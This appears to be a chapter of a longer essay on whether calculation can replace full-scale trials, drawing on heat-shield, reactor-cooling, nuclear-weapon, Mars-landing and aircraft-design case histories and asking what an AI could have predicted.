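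In December 2022, an Orion capsule returned from the Moon without a crew at the end of the Artemis I mission. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reports that char had cracked and broken off the heat shield in more than 100 places. Orion's manager, Howard Hu, said in *NASA's Artemis 1 Orion spacecraft aced moon mission despite heat shield issue* that neither the computer models nor the ground tests had predicted this. Bolts that had connected the capsule to the rest of the spacecraft had also melted and eroded unexpectedly, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). But the cabin had stayed at a normal temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe.

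In December 2024 NASA explained what had happened to the char. Orion had made a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises out of it and then re-enters to land. Heating eased between the dips, but the Avcoat was still hot inside and kept producing gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable to gas, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

Before the flight, NASA tested Avcoat samples for a skip entry, but at much higher heating rates than Orion then experienced. The strong heating in the tests turned the Avcoat into permeable char quickly enough for the gas forming inside it to escape. The milder heating in flight slowed the charring while gas kept forming, so the material fared worse than it had in the tests.

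To see how this is possible, let G be the rate at which gas forms and K a measure of how easily it escapes, so that gas leaves at a rate of K times the pressure p. The pressure stops rising when K p = G, which gives

p = G ÷ K.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that stronger heating doubles G but also makes the char more permeable, which quadruples K. The pressure then falls by half. Engineers often test a part under worse conditions than it will meet in use and assume that a part that passes will also withstand milder ones. This assumption fails when a milder condition weakens the part's protection more than it reduces the load.

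Orion's 2014 flight had not revealed the problem either, partly because NASA changed the heat shield afterwards. For that flight, as for the Apollo capsules, workers had filled the cells of a honeycomb with Avcoat by hand. For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which are easier to make and inspect but turned out to be less permeable (Marín, 2026, *Artemisa II*). The 2014 capsule had also come back more slowly than a capsule returning from the Moon, so Artemis I was the first full trial of the new shield.

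Engineers took about two years to find the cause. They cut about 200 samples from the recovered shield and ran 121 new heating tests. Several of the tests used an arc jet, which blows electrically heated gas at a sample. Recent improvements to the arc jet let them imitate the heating that sensors had recorded during the flight, and the Avcoat cracked as it had on Artemis I. They also found that a few patches of the shield had been permeable from the start, and that none of these had cracked.

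Before the launch, NASA had already identified the permeable patches, and engineers could have compared the heating rates in their tests with those they expected in flight. An AI with access to the records could have pointed out the mismatch and suggested a gentler test. It would have been harder to work out that the mismatch was dangerous, because the AI would have needed to know how quickly Avcoat chars and how well gas escapes from it under gentle heating, which the earlier tests had not covered. The arc jet may not have been able to supply the right conditions before its upgrade.

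### The decision to fly Artemis II

The shield for Artemis II, the first of these missions with a crew, was of the same type. NASA considered replacing it with a newer, more permeable one but made the controversial decision to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a half-day review with outside experts and then declared "full confidence" in the shield, according to *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026). NASA did not send another capsule through the atmosphere first, and it still expected the shield to lose some char, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, published before the landing.

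Orion returned with four astronauts on 10 April 2026. The table compares the two missions, using figures from Marín and from an Ars Technica article that *Raumfahrt* (2026) reproduces.

| | Artemis I | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Time exposed to high heat | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Greatest possible distance from entry to landing | 4,800 nautical miles | 1,775 nautical miles |
| Places where the shield lost char | 103 | 9 |

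The separation bolts, which NASA had modified slightly, showed no erosion this time. Soon after the landing, NASA (2026) reported that the shield's behavior was consistent with the arc-jet tests done since Artemis I. In October, after more detailed analysis, NASA confirmed that the shield had performed as expected.

The prediction succeeded, and a crew's safety depended on it. The engineers had identified the cause and calculated what a different path would do, and char loss fell by about 90%. But the prediction relied on Artemis I, because that flight revealed the problem and its sensors recorded the heating that the engineers had to reproduce on the ground.

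The new path also reduced the distance Orion could travel after entry by 63%, which left fewer places to land if the weather turned bad. From Artemis III onwards, NASA plans to use more permeable Avcoat to restore much of the lost distance. The permeable patches on Artemis I suggest that this will work, but nobody has yet flown a whole shield of the new material.

### The Idaho cooling tests

Tests that differ from real use can also make a device look more dangerous than it is. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, and an emergency system has to inject more before the fuel overheats. In 1970 and 1971, engineers at the government's reactor testing station in Idaho tested such a system on Semiscale, a small rig with an electrically heated imitation core only nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape and pumped in emergency water, but steam held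 the emergency water back, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

The results suggested that regulators would have to reduce the safety margins they had assumed for commercial reactors, according to a history published by Idaho National Laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on the problem. A larger experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), might have settled the question, but it was years behind schedule. Builders had broken ground in October 1964, and a change in the fuel's metal casing had already forced engineers to redo the safety studies, according to the laboratory.

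Size matters in such a test because the area of a vessel's walls grows as the square of its length, L, while its volume grows as the cube:

area ÷ volume ∝ L² ÷ L³ = 1 ÷ L.

A vessel one tenth the size in every dimension has ten times as much hot wall for each litre of water. The walls can boil off a larger share of the incoming water, and the extra steam makes it harder for the rest to get in. Semiscale also had simpler piping than a power reactor, which gave the steam fewer ways out.

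LOFT used a small but real nuclear reactor. When its operators staged a large loss of coolant in December 1978, critics were still pointing out that nobody had really tested a core cooling system in 27 years of atomic power, Time reported. The computer model had predicted that the fuel could reach 1,350°F (about 730°C) and that the emergency system would restore cooling within 90 seconds. The fuel reached only about 1,000°F (540°C), and cooling returned within 44 seconds, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

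The fuel stayed cooler because water rewetted the hot rods throughout the core, an effect the models did not represent well. EG&G Idaho, the contractor that ran the tests, found the same behaviour in a second experiment. Its analysts then calculated that rewetting was also likely in a large commercial reactor and concluded that licensing calculations for a large pipe break were more conservative than engineers had thought.

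This conclusion depends partly on calculation, because LOFT was itself much smaller than a commercial reactor. The LOFT prediction was also about 350°F too high, and was reassuring only because it erred in the safe direction. That may be enough for licensing, since a regulator mainly needs to know that the fuel will not exceed a certain temperature, but a designer who wants to know what will actually happen needs a better model.

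An AI with only the records of 1971 would have had calculations that predicted adequate cooling and an experiment in which the cooling failed. It could have worked out that Semiscale's small size exaggerated the steam problem, but it would have struggled to estimate by how much without data from a larger rig. The regulators had good reason to worry, because the safety system had failed the closest thing to a realistic test it had been given.

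Semiscale remained useful after LOFT began. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Within 24 hours the Idaho engineers had altered Semiscale's piping to resemble the damaged plant, and their results helped calm that fear.

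## Predictions that held at the first full trial

Many devices worked on the first run, so a record of failures alone would make calculation look less reliable than it is. But a device can work despite a poor prediction if the error is harmless. For successes as well as failures, we therefore need to check how close the prediction came and how much had been measured beforehand.

### Chicago Pile-1

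The first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite bricks, some containing lumps of uranium. Fermi's group built it layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. They had to predict the height at which k, the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before, would reach 1.

Neutrons escape through the surface of a pile, and a small pile loses a larger share of them than a big one. The group had therefore built a series of smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction, and measured the neutrons inside. From these measurements they calculated k for an endless stack of the same materials. By July 1942 they had enough results to choose a design for the full pile, according to Atomic Archive's *The Cubical Lattice Concept*. The US government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history published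 in 1945, gives values of k of 1.07, 1.04 and 1.03 for the three main arrangements of material, from experiments 18, 27 and 29 in the series.

The group then averaged these values and allowed for the neutrons that a real pile would lose, erring on the side of caution. The pile reached critical size, at which k is 1, at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The builders added one more layer and stopped. According to the official history, the calculated values of k had been too low. Even in an infinitely large pile, k exceeded 1 by only a few percent, so a small error in k made a large difference to the calculated height.

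During construction the group made a second, more accurate prediction. Uranium constantly releases a few neutrons by itself. If each of them leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. This comes to 10 when k is 0.9 and to 100 when k is 0.99. A graph of the neutron activity therefore shoots upwards just before the critical point, which makes it hard to extend. The inverse of the activity, however, falls steadily towards zero. Fermi's group plotted a version of this inverse, adjusted for the pile's growing size, against the number of completed layers. They extended the line to zero to see which layer would be the critical one.

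On the afternoon of 1 December 1942, readings showed that Chicago Pile-1 was close to sustaining a chain reaction. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts that two of the physicists, Zinn and Anderson, took more measurements after the last layer was in place and were certain that the pile would work. It ran the next day at about half a watt.

This was about as safe as an extrapolation can be. The group took a new measurement with each layer, so by the end it was predicting barely one step beyond the tested range. It would also have had plenty of time to react to a small overshoot, because the intensity took about four hours to double with a control rod one centimetre past the critical position.

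Other countries had the same theory but worse measurements. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the British and German programmes both mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and rejected it. The Americans corrected the British, but the Germans never found out and relied on heavy water, whose supply the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

The success in Chicago also proved less than it seemed to. Before the pile had run, the Manhattan Project was negotiating with DuPont to build the Hanford works on the same principles. But the pile ran at half a watt, too little power to reveal the xenon buildup that stopped the Hanford reactor two years later.

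### The British estimates of 1941

In July 1941, a British government committee codenamed MAUD estimated what an atomic bomb would do and what it would cost. Ord compared its estimates with the figures for the American uranium bomb of 1945.

| | MAUD estimate | Actual | Actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3.6 kilotons | about 13 kilotons | 3.6 |
| Cost of the production plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | more than 40 |
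| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 |

The yield estimate was good enough for planning, four years before anyone exploded a bomb. It looks better still once we allow for the American bomb's containing more uranium than the committee had assumed. Ord considers the estimate very close if it is read as a yield per kilogram. The same allowance would reduce the error in the running cost, but that error would remain large. (Ord's figure for the actual running cost is itself rough, because he divided the spending up to the end of 1945 by an estimated three bombs' worth of production.)

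Physicists' earlier estimates had been less accurate. Between May 1939 and February 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need fell by a factor of more than ten thousand as physicists turned to a more relevant approach. The 1939 figure was far too high, and the 1940 figure was too low.

The cost was harder to predict than the yield, which depended on a few nuclear quantities that physicists could measure on small samples. Because the industry needed to make the bomb did not yet exist, nobody could measure how often its equipment would break down or how many workers it would need. Separating uranium isotopes eventually took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. An AI that correctly predicted a new device's physics could be just as wrong about the effort needed to make it.

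### Trinity

The first atomic bomb, which used plutonium, exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The test succeeded, but the builders' prediction of the yield was further off than the one for Castle Bravo.

As late as 10 July 1945, Los Alamos scientists put the most probable yield of the Trinity test at 4,000 tons of TNT, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. They planned the test for yields from 100 to 10,000 tons and made safety provisions for up to 20,000. For many years the official yield was 21,000 tons, more than five times the most probable figure. OSTI, an office of the U.S. Department of Energy, describes the yield as four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted.

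The scientists also ran a betting pool on the yield, and most of the bets were low. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, picked 200 tons in one account and 300 in another. Kistiakowsky, a chemist who led the explosives work, bet on about 1,000 because he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations, as he recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Hans Bethe, the head of the theoretical division, chose 8,000 and Teller 45,000, according to Science Musings (1992). I. I. Rabi, a consultant, won with 18,000. He had entered late, when all the low numbers were taken.

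Rabi's win is therefore weak evidence of anyone's ability to predict yields. The official estimate is also hard to interpret, because it may have reflected doubts about whether the device would work properly more than any error in the physics. Shortly before the test, Bethe told the staff everything they knew and didn't know about the bomb. Frederick Reines, a physicist in the audience, came away feeling that they knew nothing.

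Measuring the result was difficult too. About 40 seconds after the explosion, Fermi dropped slips of paper into the blast wave and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved. A memorandum two weeks later, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* (1945), gave 21,000 to 24,000 tons. Chemists at Los Alamos analysed the debris and estimated about 18,000 tons, with an uncertainty of about 20%. Their instruments were crude, and their samples did not all contain the same mixture of debris.

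In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) calculated a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from 13 samples of the glass that formed from melted desert sand. The radioactive atoms that the first chemists counted had long since decayed, but they left slight excesses of stable atoms in the glass, which the team measured with modern instruments. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) found only 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons from four samples, but they attribute this figure to just one part of the total yield.

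If Selby and colleagues are right, Trinity released about six times the yield predicted as most probable, and exceeded even the 20,000 tons in the safety plans. The test counts as a success because the builders mainly needed the bomb to explode with at least a certain force. If the yield had instead been a sixth of the prediction, or about 650 tons, we would probably now list Trinity among the failures.

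### Hiroshima

The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had never had a full trial. The earlier *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* scheduled a full test of the plutonium bomb, which was giving the scientists much more trouble. Ord describes the uranium bomb as easy to design by comparison.

*Plan of Operations* (1945), a memorandum to Groves dated 24 July, predicted that the explosion would exceed 10,000 tons and might reach 30,000. The accepted yield is about 13,000 tons, so the prediction held, although the result was near the bottom of a wide range. Because the mission was poorly recorded, estimates of the yield have run from 6,000 to 23,000 tons, and the prediction would have been wrong if the true figure were at the low end.

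Los Alamos had not tested the complete Hiroshima bomb, but it had measured the relevant nuclear properties of uranium in the laboratory and tested the non-nuclear parts separately. The forecast also came eight days after Trinity, which used a different device but showed that a fast chain reaction could produce a large explosion. Component tests replaced a full trial for this fairly simple bomb, but an agent with no laboratory would have lacked most of what the forecasters knew.

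### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start fusion in the surrounding air or water, and that the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought accepting defeat by the Nazis would be better than running such a risk. According to Ord, further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen.

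The argument compares two flows of energy. Suppose that a bomb heats some air until its nitrogen nuclei begin to fuse. The reactions release energy, which could heat the neighbouring air and keep the process going. But the hot air also loses energy, because its fast electrons swerve as they pass the nuclei and give off radiation. Air is largely transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes. The physicists defined a safety factor,

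safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it and the burning dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed that they reacted about as often as their size would allow, and chose similarly pessimistic values elsewhere. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6 a little above 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the physicists concluded that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. The calculation also left out another process by which the electrons would pass energy to light, which would have made the real margin larger.

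The report came out a year after Trinity, so it may not show exactly how the physicists had reasoned before the test. Time's *The Work of Many Men* credits one of them, Emil Konopinski, with proving that neither the air nor the sea could ignite. The report was a little less certain and ended by recommending more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis was poor. Decades later, Teller told Web of Stories that measurements at Oak Ridge and new calculations by the physicist Lowell Wood had reduced the odds of ignition from about one in a million to one in many trillions.

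Ord doubts that the physicists managed the risk properly. He points out that Los Alamos got Castle Bravo's yield badly wrong in 1954, despite working on that calculation for much longer and knowing more about fusion. He argues that, with the whole world at stake, the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and that the later mistake makes it hard to believe it was. Wartime secrecy also ruled out outside review. He would have liked one group to analyse the problem independently and another to argue against going ahead.

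The comparison is a fair warning about confidence, but a mistake like the one in 1954 would have done much less harm in 1942, because the ignition physicists had assumed the worst about the reactions they had not measured. Bravo's yield was up to three times the prediction, which is too large an error for a safety factor of 1.6 to cover. But that factor was calculated on pessimistic assumptions and applied only at a temperature the bombs could not reach.

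Worst-case numbers protect a calculation against missing data but not against an omitted effect. The 1946 report left open the possibility that the atmosphere could burn in a more complicated way than the one it analysed. For that case, the physicists had to rely on general arguments about how quickly hot air loses energy. The outcome of Trinity cannot settle how good those arguments were, because nobody would have survived to record the result if they had been wrong.

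### The rejected hydrogen bomb

Calculation can also show that an idea will not work. From 1942, Teller and others worked on his first idea for a hydrogen bomb, later known as the "classical Super". In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay first written in 1954, Bethe (1989) recalls that the idea had two main problems. Calculations by Teller's group between 1944 and 1946 suggested that the first was reasonably well under control.

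No computer of the time could handle the full calculation, so the group had used a greatly simplified version that left out many important factors. The scientists knew this version was unreliable. The programme still accelerated after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman ordered the laboratory to pursue a hydrogen bomb.

In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the first problem by hand, with help from his colleague Everett, and found that the 1946 results were wrong. That summer Ulam and Fermi found further difficulties. Meanwhile, other scientists had run the problem on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Time reported that the first ENIAC results seemed to support Teller's side, but the complete results supported Ulam. *The spark of the Super* (Chadwick, 2026), an article by a senior scientist at Los Alamos, confirms that the calculations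 kept showing that the design would fail.

Ulam's check is the clearest success for reasoning alone in the nuclear cases. Without any new test, he and Everett did the arithmetic more carefully than the original group had, and saved the laboratory from building something that would probably not have worked. An AI could presumably have done that kind of checking much faster. But the idea had looked promising in the first place because of a flawed calculation four years earlier. Bethe did not blame Teller for that error, but he did blame him for leading the country into a major programme on the basis of results that Teller must have known were incomplete.

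Showing that a design will fail is often easier than showing that it will work. A working device has to meet every one of its requirements, so a calculation that finds one of them badly unmet is enough to reject the design, even if the rest of it is poorly understood. But that result doesn't rule out other designs. The 1950 calculations did not prove that hydrogen bombs were impossible, and in early 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed a different design, which succeeded at its first full trial, the Mike test of 1952.

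Nobody confirmed the negative prediction either, because nobody built the device. The evidence for it is that hand and machine calculations agreed. That agreement is stronger evidence than a single calculation, but it is weaker if both calculations shared an assumption, as the Castle forecasts did.

Chadwick notes that the designers of Mike had few intermediate tests to learn from. One, in 1951, was planned before the new idea appeared. Los Alamos completed the full prediction for it only about a month before the device had to leave for the Pacific. Most of the scientists expected it to work, and it did. Bethe wrote that the principle had never been seriously in doubt, but that only an experiment could show whether a particular device would behave as required.

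### Curiosity's landing on Mars

The Curiosity rover reached Mars in August 2012 at about 21,000 km per hour and had seven minutes to stop. A heat shield and a parachute removed most of the speed, then a rocket-powered platform called the sky crane lowered the rover to the ground on cables. Radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so the spacecraft had to land by itself.

NASA could not rehearse the whole landing sequence because, as the project manager, Theisinger, said in The Register's *NASA spills last details of Mars space truck trip* (2011), "you can't land on Mars on the Earth." Mars has weaker gravity and much thinner air, so no site on Earth would have tested the heat shield, parachute and rockets together under the right conditions. Another manager, Cook, said in *For NASA's Huge Mars Rover, Stakes High for Landing Success* that Mars would be the first place where the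 team did "the whole thing end-to-end".

The engineers tested the landing system in pieces. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Landing System Drop Test* (2011) shows its engineers using a duplicate rover to check the sky crane's final movements. Sell, one of the landing engineers, said in *Strange but true* (2012) that the team had run thousands of tests and simulations. They looked for ways to "break" the system so that they could build in comfortable margins, and were still afraid they had missed something.

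NASA's Langley Research Center developed a simulation of the complete descent. Way, who worked there, describes how the engineers used it to predict a statistical distribution for each part of the landing, which they later compared with the flight. Engineers produce such a distribution by running the simulation many times with slightly different values for quantities such as wind and air density, and recording how often each result occurs. The spread of the results shows how much the known uncertainties affect the outcome.

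*MSL DSENDS EDL ANALYSIS AND OPERATIONS* gives the expected landing error as less than 25 by 20 km. Curiosity landed 2.2 km from its navigation system's target, closer than the average Apollo capsule splashed down to its own. *Post-Flight EDL Entry Guidance Performance for the 2011 Mars Science Laboratory Mission* attributes the error to a late turn during the descent and a suspected tailwind.

This was an accurate prediction for a machine that had never run as a whole, partly because the stages of the landing happened one after another. The heat shield affected the parachute mainly by changing the speed, height and angle at which the parachute opened, and the parachute affected the sky crane in a similar way. Engineers could therefore test each stage across the range of conditions that the previous one might produce, much as Robert in the ball and cup workshop needed only the ball's speed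 at the end of the ramp. The spacecraft could also correct some errors by steering during entry and measuring its height and speed by radar before landing, so the engineers did not have to predict the wind exactly.

The team also had plenty of older measurements. NASA had already landed six spacecraft on Mars, and the steering method came from the Apollo capsules. The sky crane was new, but it operated near the ground at low speed, where tests on Earth could reproduce much of what mattered.

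One landing cannot show whether the predicted range was right. A miss of 2.2 km might mean that the engineers overestimated the possible error or were lucky with the wind. The landing point alone may also not show which part of a prediction was wrong, because denser air and a blunter capsule slow a spacecraft in the same way. Curiosity carried pressure sensors in its heat shield, and Schoenenberger, Van Norman and colleagues used the readings to separate the capsule's aerodynamics from the state of the atmosphere. NASA landed the Perseverance rover with the same manoeuvre in 2021, as JPL's *Here's How Curiosity's Sky Crane Changed the Way NASA Explores Mars* describes, but by then engineers had data from a full trial.

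### Digital design at Boeing

Aircraft makers have replaced many physical tests with simulation. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Its engineers used simulations to reject most of the weaker designs and reserved wind tunnel tests for the most promising ones.

The saving is real, but the problem was well suited to calculation. An airliner spends most of its flight at a steady speed with the air following the wing closely, and turbulence models work fairly well under those conditions. Boeing also had decades of measurements on similar wings to check its codes against, so its engineers were mostly interpolating. They still tested the final shape before anyone flew it.

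The 787's structure was less predictable. In 2009, shortly before the planned first flight, a ground test showed that the join between the wing and the fuselage was weaker than Boeing's computer model had predicted. Boeing had to reinforce the join before the aircraft flew, and the first flight took place more than five months late.

Boeing and the Swedish company Saab used detailed digital models to design the T-7A, a jet trainer for the U.S. Air Force. They flew the first prototype in December 2016, about three years after starting. The parts fitted together unusually well, and assembly took much less labour than normal. By 2020, Air Force officials were presenting the T-7A as an example for future aircraft, which engineers would design and test largely on computers before building anything.

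Later tests found problems. With its nose raised steeply, the aircraft tended to rock from side to side (wing rock), and Boeing had to change the flight-control software. Rocket-sled tests showed that the ejection seat might injure smaller pilots. The Air Force postponed the trainer's entry into service from 2024 to 2027. In 2023 Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, called digital engineering over-hyped, although he still expected it to save some time and money.

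Simulation codes handle problems like wing rock badly. When an aircraft's nose is high, the air separates from the wings and forms large, unsteady eddies, and turbulence models are much less reliable for these than for smooth flow. The models had been good enough to produce an aircraft that flew on the first attempt, but a military trainer also has to behave predictably in the extreme manoeuvres that student pilots get wrong. The delay is a poor measure of the models' accuracy, since parts shortages and disputes over the seat also contributed to it.

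## Nuclear weapons designed or kept without explosive tests

Pilots eventually discovered the T-7A's wing rock by flying the aircraft with its nose raised steeply. Some nuclear weapons have had no comparable test, though people judged that they would work. An American laboratory once had newcomers design a bomb on paper, and South Africa built a small arsenal without any known explosive test. The United States has maintained its warheads since 1992 without exploding one.

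### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about the Nth country problem, where N stood for however many states might follow the existing nuclear powers. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, the forerunner of today's Livermore laboratory, set out to learn how hard the design work would be by asking whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967.

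The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The managers had planned for one year, but the work took about three, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records.

The physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, said the rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A supervisor who winced at a bad idea would in effect have passed on something the laboratory had learned from real tests.

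The State Department later announced internally that the three had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson and Selden heard this verdict only after their final briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

This is the closest case in nuclear history to a test of what reasoning can do without experiment. The physicists had a library and the use of the laboratory's computers, and the declassified records mention no physical tests of their own. They noted two advantages over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read two decades of published research in related fields, much of it other people's measurements.

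The main weakness of the experiment is that nobody built the device, so the verdict was a prediction. Reviewers with experience of real tests made that prediction, and a country working alone would have had no such reviewers. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible, but until Frank spoke to them they could not tell whether they had made a subtle mistake. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outsiders can produce a good design than that they can tell it is good.

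The standard for success was also loose. The rules required a "militarily significant" yield without defining it, and "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" could mean 5 kilotons or 30. Outsiders cannot check how confident the reviewers were, because government censors removed the conclusions about the design's practicability before releasing the report.

Frank was asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it. He suggested not, and placed the participants in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Two critics of the experiment, Eby and Germain, said that the team had chosen its approach partly because the problem was scientifically appealing, whereas a government might have cared more about quick results.

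The participants considered their fission design credible without a test, but wrote that "we see no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Their opinion carries limited weight because they were newcomers and had not tried to design a thermonuclear weapon. But it fits the Castle tests, in which even experienced thermonuclear weapon designers misjudged most of the yields.

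### South Africa's arsenal

South Africa went further than the Nth Country physicists by building its weapons. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had completed six nuclear weapons and since dismantled them all, and that it had never carried out a nuclear test. International inspectors examined the programme's records and facilities and found nothing to contradict his account of the programme's end.

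South Africa prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert in the 1970s but abandoned it after the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it in 1977. Two years later, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. Some analysts believe it was a secret test by Israel, South Africa or both, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

Unless that suspicion about South Africa is right, nobody ever observed how its weapons performed, so they can't be counted as either successful or failed predictions. The Hiroshima bomb had no full test beforehand either, but its use showed that it worked.

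The arsenal may still have served its political purpose. De Klerk described it as a limited deterrent, and a deterrent can work if other governments think the weapons would probably explode. The designers did not need to predict the yield accurately for this purpose, or even prove that the weapons would work. Most civilian machines have to meet a stricter standard because they must actually work, as an airline's aircraft must fly.

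### How the United States certifies its warheads

The United States has much better evidence about its weapons. By its own count, it carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, an average of about one every 16 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* gives 1,030. The difference matches the 24 tests the United States held jointly with Britain.

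In 1992 Congress passed a moratorium on underground nuclear tests. The law lifts the prohibition if a foreign state tests after September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, but successive presidents have chosen to continue the moratorium.

The government replaced explosive tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Its scientists use simulation codes, old test results and new laboratory experiments, including some at the National Ignition Facility. They also run subcritical experiments, which produce no nuclear yield because they stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Energy Department counted 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024. Under a law passed for the 2003 budget year, the directors of three national laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces assess the weapons annually for the president and Congress.

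Maintaining a tested weapon is easier than designing one from nothing. Scientists mostly have to decide whether a design that worked in past tests still works after years of ageing and after some parts have been replaced. If the changes are small, the weapon stays close to the tested range. A new design would be further outside that range, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts fear new warheads could lead to demands for explosive tests.

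Inspections can find some kinds of fault without any explosion. Suppose that a fraction f of the warheads of one type has a visible defect, and that inspectors take apart n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one defective warhead is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one warhead in ten is defective, 22 inspections give a 90% chance of finding the problem. If only one in a hundred is defective, the chance falls to 20%. These figures assume that inspectors would recognise the defect. If the mistake is in the design, every warhead will have it and still match the drawings exactly, so inspecting more of them won't reveal it.

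The long series of favourable assessments is therefore less reassuring than the same number of successful tests would be. The assessments rely on many of the same codes and the same old test results, so they could all contain the same error, as the Castle forecasts did. No explosion since 1992 has confirmed or contradicted any of them.

### Whether earlier test bans hid faults

American weapons scientists had argued about this risk before the moratorium. The United States had stopped testing once before, from 1958 to 1961, and some warheads that entered service around that time were later found to have serious faults. By the 1980s, supporters of testing were citing problems in 14 designs adopted since 1958. Members of Congress asked whether such problems proved that explosive tests were necessary, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture (building new copies of an existing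 warhead) would be enough.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on stockpile reliability*, defended the need for explosive tests and stressed that reliability was only one of the reasons for them. Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, disagreed. He reviewed the 14 designs and concluded that the experience with them had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. He thought high confidence in the existing warheads was justified and could extend to remanufactured ones without explosive proof tests. All four worked at Livermore, so institutional rivalry alone does not explain their disagreement.

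The main question was how far the old faults could be generalised. Similar faults could exist in any stockpile if the old ones came from ordinary weaknesses in how people predict a weapon's behaviour. But if they came from putting insufficiently tested designs into service, they were little evidence about designs that had since been tested properly. Kidder had suggested the second view in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to the analyst J. W. Rosengren. He wrote that if the stockpile did contain weapons that nobody had thoroughly tested, the government should identify them and correct the problem.

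Kidder's position supports confidence in old warheads because they were thoroughly tested. It gives much less support to new designs that have never had a full trial. Someone could therefore accept everything he wrote about the 1987 stockpile and still doubt the Nth Country design.

In 2012, a National Academies committee similarly judged that the United States had the technical ability to keep its existing weapons safe and reliable for the foreseeable future without explosive tests, provided that it stayed committed to stewardship and paid for it. The committee had 20 years of experience since the last test to draw on, but that experience consisted of better simulations and experiments, with no new explosive tests to check them against.

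### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said in a television interview that without tests "you don't really know how they're gonna work", as AIP reported.

In one sense he was right, because no calculation can replace observing a complete device. But a government has to decide whether the remaining doubt justifies an explosive test, and most of the responsible officials have said it doesn't. Brandon Williams, who now leads the National Nuclear Security Administration, told senators before his appointment that he would not recommend testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of the nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification and its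 finding that explosive tests were unnecessary. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) also reports that some experts disagree and believe only such tests can verify that ageing warheads are reliable.

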